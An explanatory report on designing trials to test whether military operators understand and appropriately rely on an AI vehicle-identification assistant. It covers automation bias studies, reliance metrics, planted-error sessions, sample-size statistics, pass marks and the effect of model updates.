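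Few experiments on reliance have tested professionals. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay people, and 7 used a simulated AI. RAIR appeared in 10 of the experiments and RSR in 9. Most measured reliance in a single session, so they show little about how it develops over weeks of use.

Military researchers usually discuss this subject in terms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Operators show it when they act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite, rejecting a system that should be followed, is algorithm aversion. Both have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries contributed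 to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a two-step identification test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most background.

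Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know a little about AI and overestimate how much they know. But their main outcome was switching, whether or not the advice was right, so the curve doesn't show who switched wrongly. In a more informative additional analysis, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more background in AI used the system's advice more accurately, with a score that rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that background knowledge helped people judge advice when they could not rely on their own skill.

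In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When the analysis included only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets also made sensible use of information about reliability, switching nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing.

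Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who could have got 50 per cent by guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In addition, the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

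The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, nearly the same as the public's 45.1, and describes this as algorithm aversion. But the cadets' figure probably includes rounds in which the advice agreed with their first answer, so they had nothing to switch to. Their percentages are based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which would be about 524 (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions). If about half of that advice was right, the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions to reach 44.4 per cent. RAIR leaves out rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, and testers would need to recalculate the figures without them to learn whether the cadets were averse to the AI.

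### Deciding first, agreeing and following a rule

The two-step procedure may change what it measures. Operators in the cell normally see the recommendation with the report, and committing to an answer first may make them think harder or make them reluctant to change it. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, one of those that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. There was no clear difference in accuracy or error rates between those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's assessment and those who saw it from the start. But Raees and Papangelis's list of methods that improved reliance includes those that force people to think before accepting advice.

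Testers can measure the effect on their own operators by giving each report in two steps to half of the operators and in one step to the rest, then comparing final accuracy on the reports where the assistant is wrong. If operators' final answers are right on 20 per cent of these reports with two steps and 10 per cent with one, the 10 per cent figure is the better guide to ordinary work.

The first answers may not stay independent of the assistant either. In the study by von Felten and colleagues, people who used the dengue-heavy tool became more likely over the session to choose dengue in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the advice for that patient. An operator whose first answers have shifted toward the assistant's will disagree with it less often, and RAIR and RSR won't show the change. Testers can detect it by having operators judge a set of reports before they use the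 assistant and a similar set afterwards.

More seriously, both scores leave out every report on which the operator and the assistant agree from the start. In the example these are 70 of the 100 reports, including 10 on which both are wrong, so an ambulance may be logged as a military truck without anyone objecting. Agreement can also make people less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. The confidence question does cover these reports. If the operator gives the assistant 95 per cent on the 60 reports where both are right and 70 per cent on the 10 where both are wrong, she has some sense of the danger even though her labels on those 10 are wrong. Giving 95 per cent on both sets would show that she has no sense of it.

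Operators can also get good scores by following a rule of thumb. In one version of the example, the only useful clue is whether the report rests on a thermal image taken in rain. An operator who has memorised "in rain, keep your own answer; otherwise, follow the assistant" gets an RAIR of 0.80, an RSR of 0.60 and a final accuracy of 82 per cent. This accuracy equals the rational benchmark, so both of her losses are 0.

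Like the operator who learned about rain from a training note, she knows when the assistant is likely to be wrong but may not know why, and her rule could fail after the next software update. Testers can check whether an operator knows why by adding reports that pair a rain-blurred thermal image with a clear daylight photograph of the same vehicles, after confirming that the assistant is reliable on such reports. An operator who knows that rain matters because it hides the shape of the vehicles will be more willing to follow the assistant there, while one who knows only the rule will keep overruling it.

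## Running one trial and deciding whether understanding is sufficient

A commander deciding whether to field the assistant needs several of these measures from the same operators, along with a measure of how well they work without it. Suppose the identification cell can provide twelve operators who have used the assistant for some weeks. Testers feed in old reports whose ground truth they know at the pace of a normal shift, about twelve an hour, with the usual radio traffic and an officer waiting for answers.

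Students would be easier to recruit, but their scores would be a poor guide to what trained operators can reach. Most published scores have the same problem, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Their results also suggest that a feature that looks helpful may not help. Seven of the experiments found that a change to the system or the procedure improved appropriate reliance, five found that it did harm, and six found no clear effect.

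### Four ways of working on the same reports

Each operator works in four conditions, with different reports in each:

| What the operator receives | What testers learn by comparison |
|---|---|
| The report, images, map and log only | How well the cell does without the assistant |
| The same, plus a recommendation | What the recommendation adds or spoils |
| The same, plus a recommendation and its rationale | What the rationale adds |
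| The same, plus a recommendation and an empty rationale | Whether the content of the rationale matters, or only its presence |

An empty rationale has the length and tone of a real one but gives no reason. Testers could write that the assistant considered the patrol's text, the images and the map together before reaching its assessment. They could also include true but irrelevant details, such as the patrol's call sign. They should not borrow a rationale from another report, because operators would notice the mismatch and object to it as an error.

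In the first condition, the cell works in its old way. Green and colleagues recommend comparing any system meant to improve situation awareness with the old way of working. They also recommend specifying in the requirement, in advance, which of Endsley's levels should improve and how. They cite an early study by Endsley in which an objective test showed that pilots were better at finding enemy aircraft with a new avionics system than with the one it replaced.

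Suppose the four conditions produce these percentages of right final judgments:

| | No assistant | Recommendation only | With rationale | With empty rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a right recommendation | 72 | 88 | 91 | 90 |
| Reports with a wrong recommendation | 70 | 48 | 50 | 49 |

The recommendation helps a great deal when it is right and does even more damage when it is wrong. The rationale appears to add two or three points, but an empty rationale adds nearly as much, so hardly any of the benefit comes from the reasons. Without the last column, a supplier could attribute the whole benefit to the reasons.

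Chen and Talwalkar, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, report similarly disappointing results with real operators. When professional fraud analysts judged past online purchases, none of three popular kinds of explanation improved their decisions over seeing the system's prediction alone. In a second study, stand-in participants matched scientific papers to reviewers. Most of those who saw explanations thought the highlighted text was helpful, yet they made worse decisions. Highlighting passages that the paper and the reviewer's profile had in common did improve the matches, although this explained nothing about the system.

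With twelve operators, testers should rotate everyone through all four conditions in different orders, and rotate the reports so that each one appears in every condition. If they instead assigned three people to each condition, the result would mostly reflect who those three people were. The drawback of rotating is that habits carry over. After an hour of empty rationales, an operator may stop reading rationales altogether. Testers can check for this by looking separately at the first condition each operator worked in, though with so few people they would see only a large effect.

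Operators' time is scarce, and the fraud analysts had to leave their regular work to take part. Chen and Talwalkar therefore suggest first screening out weak designs with a simulation that doesn't need operators. Testers train a model to find the right answer from exactly the information an operator would see. If adding the rationale doesn't improve the model's answers, the rationale may not be worth testing on people. In the fraud study, the simulation matched the analysts' negative result, but it doesn't imitate how people decide, so it can't replace the trial.

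### An order that does not coach

Almost every measure teaches operators something about the next one. A freeze with a question about the drone image sends them to the drone images for the rest of the day. The sessions should therefore start with the one that gives least away:

| Session | Reports per operator | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary shifts with the assistant as issued | 500, of which 10 have planted errors | Operators have no hint yet of what testers are looking for |
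| 2. The four conditions | 200, of which 40 are paired with a wrong recommendation | Frequent errors would have made operators suspicious in session 1 |
| 3. Judgments before and after the recommendation | 100 | Deciding first may change how operators use the assistant |
| 4. Freezes with questions | 40 | The questions point to details that operators may have overlooked |
| 5. Prediction tests | 80 | Operators have to study rationales that they might skip at work |

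The last three sessions need to be separate from ordinary shifts and from one another. Testers can also collect a short reason from operators for each objection in sessions 1 and 2, and give them a questionnaire at the end of session 1. Testers should wait until session 3 to ask how likely a recommendation is to be right, because asking this about every report during an ordinary shift would invite doubts that operators might not otherwise have. Nobody should hear any results until session 5 is over.

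By session 5, operators have seen dozens of planted errors, which may have distorted what they expect of the assistant. If the headquarters has other operators with the same training, testers can check for this by giving them only the prediction test and comparing the two groups' scores.

At twelve reports an hour, the first session alone takes about 42 hours per person. A commander who can't spare that much time could drop the session, but would then have no evidence of how operators cope when errors are rare.

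### How many errors and how many operators

Suppose an operator catches 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70 per cent. Another 40 errors of the same kind would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion p observed in n cases, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the range is about 55 to 82 per cent. If the job requires 75 per cent, testers can't tell whether this operator meets the requirement. To halve the width of the range, they must test the operator on four times as many errors. If the operator catches 112 out of 160, the range is 62 to 77 per cent.

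Showing a lower miss rate requires more planted errors, even if the operator catches them all. An operator who misses 5 per cent of errors has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all n errors in a trial. That chance is 5.1 per cent for 58 errors and 4.8 per cent for 59. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, testers therefore need at least 59 planted errors with none missed, or 93 if they allow one miss. To show that it is below 1 per cent, they need 299 with none missed.

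Such a test also fails many good operators. An operator who misses only 2 per cent of errors has about a 70 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 59 (1 − 0.98⁵⁹) and so failing. A larger test that allows a few misses would fail fewer of these operators.

Testers may hope to reach these numbers by adding up the answers of all twelve operators. Twelve people with 40 errors each give 480 answers, but these are worth far less than 480 answers from 480 people, because an operator who never opens the images will miss the ambulance every time. A common correction divides the number of answers by

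1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With m = 40 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 4.9, so the 480 answers are worth about 98. If 120 operators had judged four errors each, the same 480 answers would be worth about 370.

A simple precaution is to calculate a score for each operator and treat the twelve scores as the data. Suppose they average 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 16 points. The margin of error is then about plus or minus 10 points, compared with 4 if testers wrongly treated all 480 answers as independent. Answers about the same report also resemble one another, because some errors are easier than others for everybody. A statistician can allow for both operators and reports in one model, but no model can make up for having only twelve people or only ten kinds of ambulance photograph.

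Pooling results across operators can also hide a weak one. If testers spread 59 errors over twelve people, each gets about five. An operator who misses 15 per cent of errors has a 44 per cent chance of catching all five.

Comparing two conditions takes even more cases. Testers need about 350 errors in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 70 per cent, even if every answer is independent. The 200-report session supplies 120 per condition. That is enough to detect the 22-point drop in performance caused by wrong recommendations in the example, but the one-point difference between real and empty rationales could easily be chance. Testers could conclude at most that real rationales don't bring a large benefit over empty ones.

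### Reading mixed results

An operator may correctly answer questions about where the trucks are going and who drives them, but predict the assistant's recommendations badly. She may do fine in her own sector but have trouble when she moves to an unfamiliar one and has to decide how much weight to give a recommendation. Before sending her for training, testers should check how often the assistant gives the same answer when shown the same case again, because nobody can predict an assistant that answers inconsistently. If it is consistent and she improves after studying examples of its output, training should help. If the whole group studies the rationales and still can't predict the assistant, the rationales or the assistant need changing.

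Good predictions with poor error detection suggest a different fault. The operator has learned to predict the assistant's recommendations but not to recognize when they are wrong, which can easily happen if operators never find out what the vehicles turned out to be. Testers could give him feedback by showing him past recommendations beside the correct answers, along with a table of the assistant's accuracy by type of report. Easier access to the evidence may also help if the image takes six clicks to open. Testers could also check how the same operators did on those reports without the assistant. If they were wrong just as often, the material may not contain the answer, and in that case neither training nor a better rationale will help.

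The most awkward pattern for a commander is when operators notice errors but don't act on them. In session 3 an operator might put the chance that a recommendation is right at 30 per cent and approve it anyway. In an interview she might explain that approving takes one click, while objecting takes a form and a call to an officer who has already complained about her objections this week. More lessons about the assistant would not help her. The commander has to make objecting as quick as approving, allow time for second looks and stop treating the people who ask for them as a nuisance. Testers should count an approval towards this pattern only if the operator thought the recommendation more likely wrong than right, since it can be sensible to approve a doubtful one when the alternative is worse.

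Operators may also catch most errors in session 2, where one report in five has a wrong recommendation, but few of those in session 1, where one in fifty does. In that case, they have the knowledge but lose the habit of using it. Shorter shifts or occasional planted errors in exercises are more likely to help than further instruction. All these interpretations depend on differences larger than the margins of error, and with twelve operators, a five-point gap between two scores is too small to count as a pattern.

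### Two studies that took several measures

Researchers who measure more than one thing often get mixed results. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people with AI experience check 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. The researchers chose the alerts so that the system's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. One group saw only the system's verdict, a second could also explore charts of the reasons on a dashboard, and a third could ask a language model, Llama 3.1, about the same evidence. Participants judged each alert before and after using their interface.

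| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Judged by accuracy alone, both interfaces succeeded. Participants rated the conversation slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). But people who could question a language model scored 71 per cent, and they would have scored 70 per cent by accepting all 20 of the system's verdicts. The fall in their relative self-reliance (RSR) suggests that they often gave up right answers when the system was wrong.

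If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, it follows from the agreement and accuracy figures that the verdict-only group accepted, on average, about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. The dashboard group accepted about 13 and 4.2, and the conversation group 13 and 4.8. The dashboard therefore improved on the verdict alone, because people accepted more right verdicts without accepting more wrong ones, even though the dashboard group's RSR was only half that of the verdict-only group. RSR leaves out participants who at first accepted a wrong verdict and rejected it after studying the charts, so a tester who had only RSR would have underrated the dashboard.

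With six wrong verdicts per person, RSR often depended on two or three decisions. The significance tests compared all three groups at once, so the gap between the dashboard and the conversation could be due to chance. The test statistic for RSR was 38, but 57 people with such varied scores should produce about 10. Nguyen and colleagues may have counted several results from each person as if they were independent. An overall difference would probably remain under a stricter count. The participants knew about AI, but the study didn't require them to be drone operators.

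In *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, a study in *Cognition, Technology & Work*, the measures agreed. Participants made a high-stakes decision with a system that recommended a course of action. The researchers varied how much relevant information participants had, how they assessed the proposed solution and how reliable the system was. Giving participants the information that the system used improved their situation awareness and performance, brought their trust closer to the level the system warranted, and reduced over-reliance. Participants could also identify where the system's advice became unreliable.

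This is encouraging for the cell, which can fairly easily put the map, the images and the earlier sightings next to the recommendation. It also fits the reviewer-matching study, in which people did better with relevant evidence than with explanations of the model. But people with more information may rely less on bad advice because they can work out more of the answer themselves. They would then do no better than before on a case where that information was missing. A prediction test would help to show whether they understand the system better or are solving the problem without it.

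### What official texts demand and what testers do

None of the main official texts sets a score that operators must reach. The principal US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the update left unchanged the core of the older policy, which is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the system can and cannot do. It does not specify an error rate or a number of test cases.

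It may not even apply to the identification cell, whose assistant labels vehicles but does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

The directive is also due to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews thereafter, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum is also meant to speed up adoption and keep fielded systems controllable. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that he was concerned the update could reduce testing or leave less room for operators' judgment. The deadline fell in early September (Washington Examiner, *Trump’s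 AI mandate*), so anyone planning a trial should check which version is in force.

The memorandum also requires security and reliability tests of AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Operators of a reliable system may still not know when it fails. The Pentagon operational test office's December 2024 manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems leaves measures and thresholds to each system's test plan.

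The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to demanding understanding. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they sufficiently understand its capabilities and limitations and are less prone to automation bias. The Declaration doesn't specify how much understanding is sufficient or how a state would determine whether people have it.

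Other governments use similar words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in British policy, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles, and "meaningful human control" in a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. Leaving numbers out of such texts is defensible, since a catch rate that is fine for sorting supply requests could be disastrous for identifying ambulances. But someone closer to the cell then has to choose the number, and these phrases don't prevent them from using a questionnaire instead.

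In a 2023 paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, Green and colleagues found that surveys make up most of the situation-awareness measurement in operational tests. They say current practice is inconsistent and rarely objective because testers don't agree on what situation awareness is and because it is hard to measure without making the test less realistic. Some test teams may have improved since then, but a commander who reads that operators "demonstrated situational awareness" should ask whether anyone asked the operators a factual question.

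### If the team performs well

One can object that testing understanding measures the wrong thing, because the cell's job is to label vehicles correctly. If it mislabels fewer ambulances with the assistant than without it, people are safer, whether or not the operators could pass a test on the assistant. Pilots fly with instruments whose workings they couldn't describe. Testing also takes operators off the job for days, and requiring deeper understanding could slow the cell down or lead operators to overrule a system that is better than they are. The link between awareness and performance is also weak, so a commander might reject a good team because of a mediocre awareness score.

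The objection is strongest where the work is stable and bad results show up quickly. The cell has neither advantage, because its enemy can study what fools the assistant and paint a launcher accordingly, and it may be months before anybody learns what was in the trucks. Good trial results hold only for the conditions of the trial, and operators who got them by approving everything have no protection when the assistant becomes inaccurate.

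Performance figures also provide the least evidence about the most serious mistakes. If the commander wants 95 per cent confidence that the cell misidentifies fewer than one in 1,000 ambulances as military, testers would need to show it about 3,000 ambulances and see no mistakes. By planting a few dozen errors in the labels, they can find out much sooner whether operators approve labels without opening the image.

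How much operators need to understand depends largely on what the commander claims. If the commander claims only that the cell labels vehicles accurately under stated conditions, a large enough performance test can support that, and tests of understanding are optional. But a claim that a person checks each recommendation and will stop the bad ones requires somebody to test whether that person can. Military officials rely on this second claim. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official places responsibility for lawful use with the human operator and the chain of command. It is hard to see how an operator can carry that responsibility for a judgment she had no means of questioning. If the trial shows that the cell does equally well when operators approve everything, their approval adds no safety, and the headquarters needs another safeguard.

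### Pass marks, training and updates

Testers and the commander should write down the pass mark before the trial, starting from the harm they are willing to risk. It means little if the people who want the assistant choose it after seeing the results. For example, the commander might accept that at most one in 200 civilian vehicles (0.5 per cent) leaves the cell labelled "military" because an operator approved the assistant's mistake. If the assistant mislabels 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military, operators must catch at least three quarters of those mistakes, because 2 per cent × 0.25 = 0.5 per cent.

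A trial shows that an operator's true catch rate is above 75 per cent only if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is above 75, which takes 36 catches out of 40. An operator who catches 32 may well be good enough, but the trial hasn't shown it. The written plan should specify what happens then, such as testing the operator further, adding a second reader or limiting the assistant to daylight reports. For a claim about ordinary shifts, the 75 per cent threshold should apply to catches made when errors are rare.

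The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, or an operator could pass by objecting to every recommendation. Each essential measure should have its own pass mark instead of being averaged with the others. The plan should name one or two measures that decide whether understanding is sufficient and use the rest to explain a failure, because a team that can choose among ten results after the trial will usually find one it likes.

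Once a pass mark exists, instructors will teach to it. This is fine if operators learn to open the drone image and keep doing so at work, but it is a problem if they learn only how to pass the test. To tell the difference, testers can leave one type of error out of all training and compare its catch rate with the rate for errors that were taught. Suppose the catch rate for wrong distances rises from 50 to 85 per cent after a course, while the rate for missing evidence, which the course left out, stays at 50. The course has then taught operators to check distances but not to notice missing evidence. Test reports should be new each time and kept from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the assistant to those cases.

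A result also goes out of date when the assistant changes. The June memorandum directs the rapid adoption of advanced models from several suppliers, so a cell could have a different model long before its next yearly review. An update can raise overall accuracy and still make operators worse at catching errors. Suppose the old version failed on thermal images taken in rain, and the new one handles rain well but fails in fog. Operators who learned to distrust the assistant only in rain will now overrule good recommendations in rain and approve bad ones in fog.

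Testers don't have to repeat the whole trial for every update. Without operators present, they can run the old and new versions several times each on the same 500 reports with known answers, and see which recommendations change and where the errors now fall. If very few recommendations change and the errors are of the same kinds, a short prediction test is probably enough. If errors appear in a new kind of report, testers need to tell operators about it and then test them on a new set of planted errors that includes it. Changes to the rationales also matter, even when every label stays the same, because a more confident tone may persuade operators to approve recommendations they used to question. Changes to the instructions or settings that the headquarters gives the model matter too, and the supplier may not announce them.
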